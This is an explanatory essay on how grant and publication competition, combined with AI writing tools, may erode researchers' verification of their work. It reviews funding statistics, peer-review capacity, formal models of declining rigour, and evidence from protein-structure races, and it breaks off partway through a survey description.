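# How academic funding competition shapes verification norms for AI-assisted research

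## How research is funded and checked, and where AI enters

Academic researchers compete for grants and jobs, and their publication record counts heavily toward both. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, they have also had tools that draft grant applications, write code, run analyses and produce whole papers with far less time and effort, but someone still has to check whether the results are correct. Funders, publishers and people who study science worry that competition and these tools together weaken researchers' habits of checking their work, because a person who can produce twice as much, and is rewarded for it, has less reason to stop and check. It is fairly hard to tell whether this has happened, because the visible symptoms (false references, faulty papers, overloaded reviewers) could have several other causes.

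### Grants, posts and the counting of papers

Public research money is either core (or block) funding, which goes to an institution that decides how to use it, or competitive funding, which goes to applicants whom a panel selects. Before the 1970s, most Western governments gave institutions block grants with few conditions, then relied more and more on fixed-term competitive project grants, according to a briefing from the Australian Parliamentary Library. Many countries use both. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, pays universities a block grant alongside its competitive awards. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) have often lasted four to five years, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS, 2026), so a laboratory that depends on them has to keep applying.

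The success rate is the share of applications that a funder approves. For NIH research project grants, it fell from 21.3% in 2023 to 13.0% in 2025, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). The European Research Council funded 421 of 4,807 proposals, or 8.8%, in its latest call for early-career researchers (ERC, 2026), down from 12.2% in the previous call, according to EU-Büro's *Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026*.

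Applications have grown at both funders, but these numbers aren't necessarily a sign of AI-written applications, because a success rate also falls when a funder makes fewer awards. UKRI's success rate dropped from 27% to 19% over two years, even though it assessed about a third fewer applications, because it made less than half as many awards. NIH spent 3% more on project grants in 2025 than in 2024 but made a fifth fewer new ones, partly because it funded more grants years in advance.

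Publications matter at each of these stages. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 121 countries. After weighting by each country's number of researchers, 97% of the policies mention research outputs, 79% mention funding won, about 61% mention the number of publications, and 33.5% mention ethics and integrity. These figures don't measure how much weight committees give each criterion, but the pattern shows a loop in which papers help researchers win grants, and both help them win the posts from which they apply for the next grant. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, add that hiring, promotion and grant panels all use past output to predict future ability. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in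 *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, think paper counts were always a crude proxy and that easily produced machine-written papers make them meaningless.

### One paper, from idea to print

Verification means checking that a claim, number, citation, piece of code or proof is correct before others rely on it. A paper reporting an ordinary data analysis passes several people who could do this, though what each can see differs a good deal.

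Only the author sees all the raw data, every version of the code, the analyses that led nowhere and the sources behind the references. Checking at this stage means rerunning the code, recomputing the numbers in the tables and opening the cited papers, and nobody watches whether the author does it. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about references, and 41.5% of authors admitted pasting in ready-made entries without checking them. The figure is rough, because the survey had only 94 usable answers and people tend to under-report this sort of thing.

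Co-authors are the next check on a paper. They all put their names to the whole paper, but they usually divide the work, and the only one who understands the statistics may well be the one who ran them.

Many authors then post a preprint, a version that anyone can read before a journal has reviewed it. On arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, moderators check submissions before they appear, mainly to see that they are on topic and look like scholarship. The server's policy holds the human authors responsible for correctness, according to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026).

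A journal editor decides whether a manuscript merits review, picks the reviewers, and can ask for the data. *CODECHECK*, a 2021 proposal for running authors' code during peer review, which is still rare, reports that the editor Tsuyoshi Miyakawa requested raw data from 41 authors before sending their manuscripts out. Of these, 21 withdrew, and the journal rejected 19 of the remaining 20 after review. The withdrawals do not prove that the data were bad or missing, since an author can take the paper to a journal that does not ask for data.

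Peer reviewers, usually two or three specialists, are unpaid. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimated in *A billion-dollar donation* that reviewers spent over 100 million hours on the work in 2020, and that the US reviewers' time alone was worth more than $1.5 billion. Reviewers judge whether a question is new and whether the methods described suit it, but they mostly cannot see whether the author carried out those methods properly. *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts*, written from the perspective of statistical reviewers, explains that they cannot vouch for the programming because journals rarely require data and code. In machine learning, reviewers would have to retrain models to rule out forged results, and *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that they are unlikely to have the time or resources.

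Reviewers also spend little effort on references. Interviews for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) found that they check selectively and put novelty first. One reviewer said, "I don't have time to review every reference paper." In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly. Editors' instructions may not help. In reviews of clinical trials, the tasks that matter most are not the ones editors most often request, according to *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial*.

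After publication, any checking falls to readers. Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2025), in *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, surveyed 452 professors in the United States and India. More than half in each country had tried to repeat someone else's published work. Of those who tried, 34% in the United States and 15% in India reported full success. Only about one in twenty of the people invited took part, and those who had run into trouble may have been more likely to respond. Funding for this work is also scarce. A mechanical engineer in the survey remarked that agencies rarely fund the new work researchers propose, let alone proposals to repeat "someone else's iffy work". When a reader finds a serious error, the journal may retract the paper, or formally withdraw it.

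### Norms, rules, practice and enforcement

Two terms for this later checking are easy to confuse. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a National Academies report that the US Congress requested, defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results from a new study of the same question with its own data. A result can have one without the other. For example, code that runs perfectly on a biased sample gives the same wrong number every time. A failed replication does not prove an error, because it may reveal a previously unknown difference between two populations. Verification is broader than both and includes opening a cited paper to check what it found.

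A verification norm is a shared expectation about who must check what, and before which step. It differs from the written rule, from what people do, and from enforcement, meaning what happens to someone who does not comply. With reference lists, for example, most researchers would say that people should read what they cite, and journals' written rules make authors responsible for their papers. But four in ten authors in the small survey above paste in references without checking them, and few reviewers look closely enough to notice.

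Research practice does not always follow formal rules. Castellacci and colleagues report that publishers wrote rules on disclosing AI use within months of ChatGPT's release. Disclosure still remains at one to two percent in the fields where it has been measured. Researchers can also break a norm they still hold. If someone feels uneasy about skipping a check, stricter enforcement might be enough to restore the habit. But once colleagues no longer expect the check at all, enforcement is the only thing left to make researchers do it.

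### The suspected chain

The argument that funding competition and AI together weaken verification has four links:

1. Competition rewards output.
2. AI cuts the cost of producing research more than the cost of checking it.
3. Authors therefore check less.
4. Journals and funders cannot make up the difference.

Promotion policies support the claim that competition rewards output. More importantly, competition hardly rewards checking, because panels cannot see it. Suppose two equally able applicants each save ten hours on a paper by using AI. One uses the time to rerun the code and read the sources, and the other starts the next paper. Only the second applicant's extra work shows on a CV. Errors may surface later, but often after the panel has decided. In a survey by Chakravorti and colleagues, 58% of the American professors and 46% of the Indian professors named publication pressure as a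 cause of irreproducible work, though the survey recorded opinions and did not measure the effect of that pressure.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, observes that writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of labour, which kept out much careless work before any reviewer saw it. AI weakens that filter. Checkers still have to find the central claims, locate the evidence for them, recover unstated assumptions and test whether the evidence supports the claims. Each checker has to reconstruct an argument that the author organised only once. If a field has H hours for checking and a proper check takes c hours, it can properly check H/c papers. Beyond that number, some papers go unchecked or all of them get a shallower check.

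The time c varies. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that a short AI answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may take minutes, and that an expert can settle in minutes what takes a novice days. AI can also lower c. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a collection of case studies with Google's models, predicts a crisis in peer review but also reports that a model following a strict self-criticism protocol found subtle flaws in advanced proofs. Ma replies that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, whereas a better checker must work through them one at a time. But an automatic checker that is inexpensive to run could work through them all. Its usefulness would depend on whether people could trust its verdicts without repeating the work. Mathematics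 is furthest along in this, because software can certify a proof of a formal statement. Even there, Celik and Al-Hashimi note, a person must confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant.

The claim that authors check less is the hardest to establish. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe how it could happen without any bad intent. An unchecked idea does no harm while everyone treats it as provisional. Once it shapes an experiment or supports another claim, the checking its author still owes becomes what they call verification debt. Each further step makes the idea's original basis harder to reconstruct, and if the author never does the checking, it is left to reviewers and readers. Some evidence points the other way. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites a survey in which 46% of scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its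 output. Those scientists still check, though the figure doesn't show whether they check enough. Researchers also copied citations from one another without reading the originals long before chatbots, so carelessness today is not by itself evidence of a decline. Showing a decline takes a comparison over time, or between more and less competitive settings.

Achim cites figures from a large journal submission system in which the share of review invitations that researchers accept fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, while invitations more than doubled. This suggests that the number of acceptances held roughly steady, so reviewers may be doing about as much as before while editors ask far more often. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a finished review had already fallen from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. For funders, a well-made proposal used to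 be some evidence that its author could do the research. Castellacci and colleagues argue that AI assistance weakens this evidence, leaving panels to find other ways of judging or to accept noisier decisions.

### Other explanations for the same symptoms

Faulty tools could produce more errors even if every author checked as much as before. When a language model invents a reference, it gives it plausible authors, a plausible title and a real journal, so an author who would catch a typing mistake at a glance will miss it. If this is the main cause, errors should fall as the tools improve, even if incentives stay the same.

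Inexperience could also explain why errors get through. A doctoral student, or a specialist working outside their own field, may check carefully but not know enough to spot a mistake. If so, errors should be more common among newcomers and decline with practice, and training would help more than changing how funders award grants.

Paper mills are businesses that sell papers to people who need publications. Competition plays a part, since their customers are often responding to the same pressure to publish. But mills never had a norm of checking. Cheap text lets them sell more, so the literature can get worse while honest researchers behave just as they did before. Signs of a mill include clusters of similar papers, and anyone who studies verification norms without removing those clusters will mistake the mills' growth for a change in ordinary researchers' habits.

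Better detection may also explain part of the rise in known errors. Software can now compare millions of references with bibliographic databases, and more people are looking for fabricated references than a few years ago. Researchers can control for this by running the same test on papers from before and after AI tools arrived, as Xu and colleagues did with conference papers from 2020 to 2025.

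## Models of scientists competing for grants and papers

Researchers were modelling how competition could lead to careless work well before ChatGPT. Such models start from a few assumptions about how scientists win posts or money and derive the consequences. They can show which assumptions the conclusion depends on, but not whether real laboratories behave that way. In the best-known model, from Smaldino and McElreath's *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), rigour declines even though nobody cheats.

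### Falling rigour without cheating

The model has 100 laboratories. Each has a level of power, P, which is its chance of detecting a real effect, and a level of effort, e, from 1 to 100. Effort covers everything a lab does to avoid false positives (results that look real but aren't), including authors' checks of their own work.

Effort slows a lab down. Its chance of starting a new study in any time step is

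h(e) = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e.

Effort also lowers the false-positive rate, α:

α = P / (1 + (1 − P)e).

Every lab starts with power P = 0.8 and effort e = 75, which gives a false positive rate of α = 0.8/16 = 0.05, the usual standard in statistics. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive new result and no negative ones, so the chance that a study of a new hypothesis leads to a paper is 0.1P + 0.9α. With power held at 0.8, these equations give the following results for three levels of effort.

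| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 time steps | False papers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.63 | 5% | 7.8 | 2.8 (36%) |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 19.9 | 13.8 (69%) |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 68 | 60 (88%) |

In the model, a lab that lowers its effort from 75 to 15 publishes two and a half times as much. It also makes slightly more true discoveries, about 6 instead of 5, because it runs more studies. But most of the gain in publications comes from extra false positives, which journals publish along with true discoveries. The false positives multiply output by about 2.1, while working faster multiplies it by about 1.2.

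At the end of each time step, the program draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten labs at random again, and the one with the most accumulated credit for publications founds a new lab. The new lab inherits its parent's habits, except that each habit that can change has a 1% chance of shifting slightly up or down.

In the model, labs that happen to put in less effort publish more, so more new labs start out with their habits, even though no lab decides to cut corners. Over a million time steps, average effort falls to a low level and false discoveries become common. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to giraffes, whose necks grew longer over generations without any giraffe stretching. Verification norms can likewise weaken without anyone deciding to abandon them. A researcher trained in a low-effort lab may sincerely believe that its routine is careful work.

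In the model, letting other labs catch errors through replication did not stop effort from collapsing, even on terms that strongly favoured replication. Labs began by devoting 1% of their studies to repeating published work, and this share could evolve. Every replication was publishable and earned half the credit of a new result. A lab whose finding held up gained a tenth of a paper's credit, and a lab whose finding failed lost 100 papers' worth. The share of replications slowly rose to about 8%. Fixing it at 25% or even 50% slowed the decline in effort, but effort still fell to its minimum.

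To see why, they ran a simpler version without evolution, in which half the labs had an effort of 75 and half an effort of 15. With enough replication, the careful labs did better on average. But some careless labs got lucky because nobody retested their false results, and these labs scored highest of all. Since the lab that reproduces is the highest scorer of ten, the lucky labs' habits spread. I think the main point of the model is that punishment lowers the average score of careless labs, while selection favors whichever lab scores highest. Replication would presumably deter carelessness better if hiring depended more on meeting a set standard and less on outscoring other labs.

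Smaldino and McElreath did not run a full sensitivity analysis, but they expect the result to hold if either negative results are harder to publish or lower effort raises a lab's output. An AI tool that made careful work as fast as careless work would remove only the second condition. Both labs in the table would then run 100 studies in 100 time steps, and the lab with an effort of 15 would still publish 26 papers, compared with 12.5 for the other lab.

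### Small studies and races to publish first

Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, reached a similar place by a different route. Their researcher does respond to incentives, and picks whichever strategy does most for a career. The researcher has a fixed budget of 2,000 data points and makes two choices: how much of it to spend on exploratory studies, which look for something new, as opposed to confirmatory ones, and how large to make each exploratory study. Each study also uses up the equivalent of 20 data points in set-up. Journals publish exploratory studies only when the result is statistically significant. The career value of the resulting papers is

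V = γN₁ + 1 − exp(−φ(N₁ + N₂)),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of exploratory and confirmatory papers. The first term is a bonus for novelty, and γ sets its size. The rest rewards the total number of papers, with each extra paper adding less than the last, and φ sets how quickly the value tails off. A committee that looks only at someone's best few papers corresponds to a high φ.

For parameter values taken from the literature, the best strategy for a scientist's career is to run many small exploratory studies with a power of only 10% to 40%, and about half the published findings are wrong as a result. Suppose one hypothesis in five is true and the false-positive rate is 5%. Out of 100 studies with 15% power, 3 detect a true effect and 4 report a false one, so more than half of the positive results are wrong. With 80% power, 16 detect a true effect and 4 report a false one. Small studies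 are still the better strategy because larger ones use far more data and a false positive counts for as much on a CV as a true one. If false positives earned nothing, the best sample size would be four times as large.

They also tested changes to the incentives. Giving less weight to striking results and considering more of a researcher's record both shift work towards confirmatory studies, though the statistical power of exploratory studies rises only a little. Stricter editorial standards for sample size and significance make more of the literature correct, until they become so strict that almost nobody tries anything new.

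Racing to publish first gives scientists another reason to keep studies small. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulates scientists who get most of the credit only if they publish first. A larger sample makes a study more reliable but takes longer to collect, which gives a rival time to publish first. As in the 2016 model, successful scientists' strategies spread. Sample sizes shrink as a result, and they shrink further when competition is more intense.

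As expected, scoop protection, where a journal will still accept a finding that someone else has just published, reduced the damage. Large rewards for negative results had the opposite effect from what reformers hope for. In the model, a paper earns the same credit whatever its study's power, and tiny studies produce negative results with little effort, so scientists ran more of them. Requiring more work to start each study, such as registering the plan in advance, improved quality because it added the most work for people running many small studies. Tiokhin and colleagues warn that faster journal decisions could make things worse.

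Neither model includes AI, but the part about start-up costs carries over fairly directly. A chatbot that drafts the protocol, the analysis code and the manuscript lowers a study's start-up costs but does little to lower the cost of recruiting another patient. In both models, lower start-up costs make many small studies more attractive relative to one large one. According to Tiokhin's account of the project, *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, one peer reviewer found the priority model's main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions". That is a fair comment on most of these models, so evidence from real scientific races matters a great deal.

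### Grant competitions as contests

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, modeled competition for grants rather than papers. They used the economic theory of contests, in which people spend resources to win a prize and the losers don't recover what they spent.

Each applicant has a project of scientific value v, which the funder can't see, and decides how strong a proposal, x, to write. Stronger proposals take more time, and a strong proposal is easier to write for a good idea than for a poor one. The applicant chooses x to maximise

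(v₀ + v) η(x) − (1 − k) c(v, x).

Here η(x) is the chance of winning with a proposal of strength x, and c is the research the applicant could have done in the time spent writing. The applicant recovers a fraction k of c because writing sharpens ideas. The term v₀ represents private rewards that come with a grant, such as promotion or prestige.

Gross and Bergstrom compared a competition that funds 45% of applicants with one that funds 15%, close to NIH's 13% in 2025. The more selective competition funds better projects on average, but the research lost to proposal writing rises faster than the value of the winning projects, so science gains less per grant. In the extreme case of a single award and reviewers who rank proposals perfectly, the loss cancels the gain entirely. Private rewards add to the loss because they push everyone to put more work into their proposals without changing who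 wins. When awards are scarce, the programme can then leave science worse off than if it had never run. Gross and Bergstrom chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size.

In the equilibrium of their 2019 model, the effort an applicant puts into a proposal depends on the value of a grant and the number of grants, but not on how hard proposals are to write. Although they did not discuss AI, the model implies that if AI halved the work needed to bring any proposal to any given strength, applicants would write stronger proposals and work as long as before. Something like this has happened without AI. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of one application in 2014, and researchers spent more time on it. If AI also made it as easy to write well about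 a poor idea as about a good one, proposals would lose their value as evidence of an idea's quality, as Castellacci and colleagues worry.

Writing grant proposals takes time from research, including time that could go to checking results. A survey that Gross and Bergstrom cite found that academics at leading US universities spent 19% of their available research time on proposals. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* describes a "Scientist's Dilemma" in which each scientist does best by submitting as many proposals as possible, although everyone would have similar chances and more time if they all submitted fewer.

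*Modelling science trustworthiness under publish or perish pressure* (2018) models how funding is divided among diligent, careless and unethical groups according to their publications. In the model, journals and funders select more suspect work when the budget shrinks. Catching fraud helps, but at the model's baseline values, the unethical group's funding dwindles away only if the detection rate exceeds about 0.77.

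### An illustration: when does skipping the check pay?

None of these models isolates the choice that AI changes most directly, which is whether to check a paper before sending it off. A small made-up example does. A lab has 1,000 hours. A paper takes W hours to produce and C hours to check, so the lab can make 1,000/(W + C) checked papers or 1,000/W unchecked ones. Let p be the expected penalty for each unchecked paper, counted in papers. If the only penalty is that a journal retracts a faulty paper and it disappears from the CV, p is simply the chance of that happening. Skipping the check pays when

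(1 − p)/W > 1/(W + C), which means p < C/(W + C).

| | W | C | Checked papers | Unchecked papers | Skipping pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 50 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 |
| AI speeds up production | 50 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| AI speeds up both equally | 50 | 12.5 | 16 | 20 | 0.2 |

Before AI, a lab that skips the check can produce five papers in the time it would take to produce four checked ones, so skipping is worthwhile unless more than one in five unchecked papers fails. Once AI cuts production to 50 hours, the check takes up half the time per paper, and the penalty for skipping it has to be far higher to make checking worthwhile. The threshold depends only on the ratio of production time (W) to checking time (C), so if checking speeds up as much as production does, the incentive to skip it returns to its pre-AI level.

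Whether faster production affects the incentive to skip verification depends on the unit of the penalty. If a lab that gets caught loses hours, for example because it has to redo the analysis, then skipping is worthwhile only when the expected loss is less than the C hours saved, and faster production makes no difference. Researchers probably fear losing a paper or damaging their reputation more, but some penalties do take the form of lost time.

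The example also assumes that every paper passes its check. Suppose instead that checking shows one paper in five to be wrong, and the lab drops it. The threshold is then 0.36 before AI and 0.6 after AI speeds up production. Even if checking took no time, the threshold would be 0.2, because a careful lab still gives up papers that a careless one would publish. The same effect accounts for most of the result in Smaldino and McElreath's model. Faster checking removes one reason to skip it, but the loss of papers remains a reason for as long as wrong papers earn credit.

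### Models that include AI

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) has a more general version of the same choice. A researcher divides one unit of effort between work that would survive careful checking, e, and work that merely looks good, 1 − e. The payoff is

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e),

where f is the reward for sound work, q is how often decisions rest on real checking, and γ is the return on looking good. Sound work disappears altogether once (1 − q)γ is at least as large as the reward for the first bit of real effort. AI raises γ because it makes imitation cheap, and a flood of papers lowers q. The lab above is a special case. Its γ is the speed advantage of skipping the check, which AI raises from 1.25 to 2, and q has to rise from 0.2 to 0.5 to hold the line.

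Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, model authors who choose between exploratory research and papers written to get accepted, and reviewers who choose between careful assessment and superficial signs of quality. Low-effort papers overload reviewers, who then rely on the superficial signs, which makes such papers more rewarding to write. This feedback can lead to a stable state in which publishing continues as usual but the accepted work is worth less. Liu and colleagues present this as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast for any particular conference.

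Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models how readers decide which papers to check. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it or check it, and knows the author's reputation, meaning the probability that a paper by that author is correct. Checking is worthwhile only for authors with middling reputations. If a correct result is worth 1 to the reader, a wrong one does damage of 2, and checking takes effort equal to 0.2, readers ignore authors with a reputation below 0.2, trust those above 0.9 and check everyone in between. As papers multiply, the field's attention gets scarcer, which has the same effect as raising the effort of checking. When that effort reaches 0.5, readers check only authors between 0.5 and 0.75, and at two-thirds they check nobody. The number of checked papers stays the same, so their share of a growing literature falls towards zero.

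In this model, readers stop reading papers by unknown researchers and stop checking papers by famous ones. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it listed only its Nobel Prize-winning co-author, compared with 65% when it listed only the junior co-author. As in the lab example, the outcome depends on how much effort writing takes relative to checking. The range of authors whose work is checked widens again if AI reduces the effort of checking proportionally faster than the effort of writing.

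Kuhle also considers readers who ask an AI for the majority view of a literature. If independent papers are right 80% of the time, the summary stays reliable until about 37% of papers repeat one AI system's answer. Beyond that point, the summary is right only when that system is right. If an AI referee accepts only half of the papers that disagree with it, the threshold falls to about 17%.

In Achim's model, an editor has to tell good work from bad before anyone reads it closely, and can see the scope of a project but not the researcher's quality. Ambitious projects used to be a reasonable signal of quality because weaker researchers found them too hard to attempt. When AI makes them easier, the editor has to demand ever broader work to distinguish the two groups, and broader work takes longer to review. The editor also has to give weak papers more scrutiny than they deserve, to stop their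 authors from imitating strong ones. Past a certain point, making research easier to produce no longer increases verified knowledge and can reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Reviewers also offer less time because their time achieves less. If the editor could observe quality directly, the same technology would never reduce either verified knowledge or reviewers' time. The pessimistic result therefore depends on AI improving the look of papers faster than it improves editors' ability to see through it. Achim also notes that total welfare may still rise, because research takes fewer resources to produce.

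*The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) simulates a funding system in which scientists can submit more proposals, refuse to review, or do both. With its default settings, if 40% of scientists submit more and 20% refuse to review, the review workload is twice what human reviewers can handle. The funding agency then uses AI reviewers to cover the excess, as far as its budget allows.

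Two other models deal with jobs. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) treats AI as speeding up an existing arms race among people seeking their first research posts. But it also notes that as economics journals became more selective, authors had to supply more robustness checks, meaning repeat analyses under different assumptions, so competition can increase the checking that reviewers can see. In *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026), applicants choose between deep study and shallow study with AI, which produces plenty of output and little understanding. Their choice depends partly on whether recruiters reward output, understanding or both, so hiring committees have some control over the result.

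### Careful research as a public good

Richardson (2025), who studies organised scientific fraud, describes science as a public goods game. Five players have $10 each and can put it into a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally. If all five contribute, each ends up with $20. If one holds back, that player ends up with $26 and the others with $16. In science the contributions are sound papers and honest reviews, and the shared benefits are careers, technology and public trust. Richardson thinks that large numbers of researchers, editors and publishers now hold back, and that retractions and similar penalties are too rare to stop them. One estimate is that fewer than 10% of paper-mill products will ever be in a journal that a major index has removed.

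This is an analogy, not a fitted model, and the evidence behind it concerns organised fraud, but Smaldino and McElreath make a related point about ordinary researchers. Groups can often sustain cooperation by rewarding those who contribute and punishing those who don't, but only if cooperators gain the same kind of benefit as free riders. Careful research produces knowledge, while jobs depend on publications. *The scientific game*, a 2026 review, gives a more hopeful account, in which scientists deal with one another repeatedly and those with bad reputations lose collaborators.

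### How well the assumptions hold

The models assume that researchers advance by publishing more papers, that most errors go uncaught, and that researchers place little value on being right for its own sake.

*Statistical Rigor and the Perils of Chance* reports that the number of first-author papers is the best predictor of academic success, followed by journal prestige. But longer publication lists don't necessarily mean hastier work. In *More Papers, Not More Output*, Leibel (2026) followed more than 200,000 early-career researchers in five fields and found that recent cohorts appear on more papers than earlier ones, but with many more co-authors. If 100 people write 100 papers in groups of four instead of pairs, they average four papers each instead of two. Once Leibel divided the credit among co-authors, output per person was flat or falling in every field.

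This weakens a common argument for the 2016 model, that growing CVs are evidence of researchers cutting corners. It doesn't refute the selection mechanism, since joining more teams is another way to win a competition based on publication counts, as Smaldino and McElreath had suggested. Leibel's data end in 2024 and cover only people who started publishing by 2020, so they provide little evidence about AI.

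The assumption of weak detection seems sound for the years before AI. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that fewer than 1% of psychology studies are ever replicated. Tiokhin reports that no reviewer of the priority model checked its code, and that one apologised for not having had the time. The team paid an outsider to check it.

The third assumption describes scientists least accurately. In the survey behind *The culture of scientific research*, respondents ranked improving their own knowledge, making discoveries that benefit society and satisfying their curiosity as their main motives. But 29% of those who commented on the effects of competition mentioned behaviour such as rushing, using less rigorous methods and cutting corners. The labs in Smaldino and McElreath's model already have complete integrity, so good intentions alone do not keep their methods rigorous. For pride to do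 so, it would have to make people work more carefully than they were trained to, and those people would then have to survive the competition. According to the 2019 review *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability*, it remains unclear whether, and how much, the strategies in these models affect what researchers do.

In the lab example, a lab that faces no penalty will still check its work out of pride if it values a checked paper sufficiently more than an unchecked one. The extra value needed is roughly C/W of an unchecked paper. Before AI, that is a quarter of a paper. When AI speeds up production but not checking, it rises to a whole paper, so a researcher whose scruples have not changed may stop checking.

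## Studies of competition and care before chatbots

Researchers have tested the models' main prediction, that competition makes scientists less careful, on real laboratories and papers. The data predate generative AI, so these studies can show whether competition reduced care when people did the work themselves, but not whether AI tools make the effect larger or smaller. Competition can mean racing a rival to publish first, trying to publish more papers, or trying to win the grant that keeps a laboratory open. Most studies measure only one of these pressures, sometimes quite indirectly.

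### Races to solve protein structures

The best evidence concerns races between scientists. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of three-dimensional protein structures. Most journals and funders have required scientists to deposit their structures there since the late 1990s, so it holds nearly all of them.

In most fields, nobody can measure how carefully a scientist did a piece of work separately from how important it was. Protein structures are an exception. In the usual method, a scientist grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and builds a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals and a better-fitting model both take time, and the scientist decides when the model is good enough. Hill and Stein combined three scores. Resolution measures how fine the detail in the X-ray data is. R-free measures how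 poorly the model fits about a tenth of the data, which the scientist kept out of the model-building as a check. The third score counts parts of the protein bent at unlikely angles, which usually means an error in the model. Staff at the archive that stores the structures calculate or validate all three scores, and in 2014 they ran the same software on every structure already there, so scientists can't inflate their own scores.

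Competition is harder to measure. Hill and Stein counted two teams as racing if they deposited structures of near-identical proteins and the losers deposited theirs before the winners' became public. About 8% of the new structures from ordinary laboratories were in such a race. But scientists hurry when they fear a rival, whether or not one exists, so Hill and Stein also estimated how attractive each protein looked before anyone solved its structure. They predicted its paper's citations from facts such as its species and the number of existing papers about it, and called the result the protein's potential. High-potential proteins (90th percentile) were about 60% more likely to be in a race than low-potential ones (10th percentile).

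The main comparison covers 16,215 proteins whose structures university and company laboratories were the first to solve. Quality is measured in standard deviations of the combined score. Time is measured from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure, so it leaves out the months spent growing crystals.

| Comparison | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-potential and low-potential proteins | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
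| The same, after subtracting the pattern among scientists with less reason to race | 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
| Human proteins and those of other species | 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |
| Proteins in an actual race and all others | 5 months shorter | No detectable difference |

The most important proteins therefore got the worst structures, and the loss of quality is large enough to matter for drug design. One rule of thumb is that designing a drug around a protein requires a structure with a resolution of 2.5 angstroms or finer (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre). About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures don't meet it.

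Allowing for protein size, which predicts difficulty well, shrinks the quality gap by only about a tenth, so the greater difficulty of important proteins seems to explain little of it. A gap of about half a standard deviation also remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, which suggests that the gap does not arise only because careless scientists are drawn to important proteins.

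Their stronger answer compares ordinary laboratories with structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded teams whose job is to map as wide a range of proteins as possible. These groups publish a paper on about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other laboratories, so they have much less to gain from coming first. On proteins of little interest, the two do equally good work. As a protein's potential rises, the genomics groups spend slightly longer on each structure, while ordinary laboratories spend less time and fall behind on quality.

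Quality still falls with potential in the genomics groups, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Either these scientists care a little about priority too, or important proteins are harder in ways that size doesn't capture. Hill and Stein subtract this decline from the larger one in ordinary laboratories to get the 0.4 in the table, which they regard as a cautious estimate. It is cautious only if hidden difficulty affects both groups alike, which isn't guaranteed because the genomics groups worked on smaller and simpler proteins on average. But I find it hard to see how hidden difficulty alone could make one group speed up on important proteins while the other slows down.

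The last row of the table fits less well. Teams in an actual race finished about five months sooner than others, yet their structures were no worse. Hill and Stein attribute this to noise, since an actual race is a poor guide to whether a scientist feared one, and a noisy measure makes effects look smaller than they are. To correct for this, they compared human proteins, which attract more rivals, with those of other species and scaled up the difference in quality accordingly. This gave a very large effect of competition. But this kind of noise should shrink the estimates for time and quality in the same proportion. The simple comparison gives an estimate about 12 times smaller for time and nearly 400 times smaller for quality, so something else must be involved. Perhaps strong laboratories are more likely to be in races that both teams finish, which would hide any loss of quality. Or human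 proteins may be harder to work with for reasons unrelated to competition, which would make the scaled-up figure too big.

### What scientists say they would skip

These scores don't directly measure which checks scientists skip when hurried. To study this, Hill and Stein ran an experiment within a survey of about 3,000 structural biologists, 309 of whom completed it. Each read about an imaginary project with promising early results. Some read that another team was very likely (above 90%) to be working on the same thing, and others that this was very unlikely (below 10%). They then said how long they would take to submit a paper and which of six steps they would take before submitting, including repeating the key experiments, running extra ones, and thoroughly reviewing the code and analysis.

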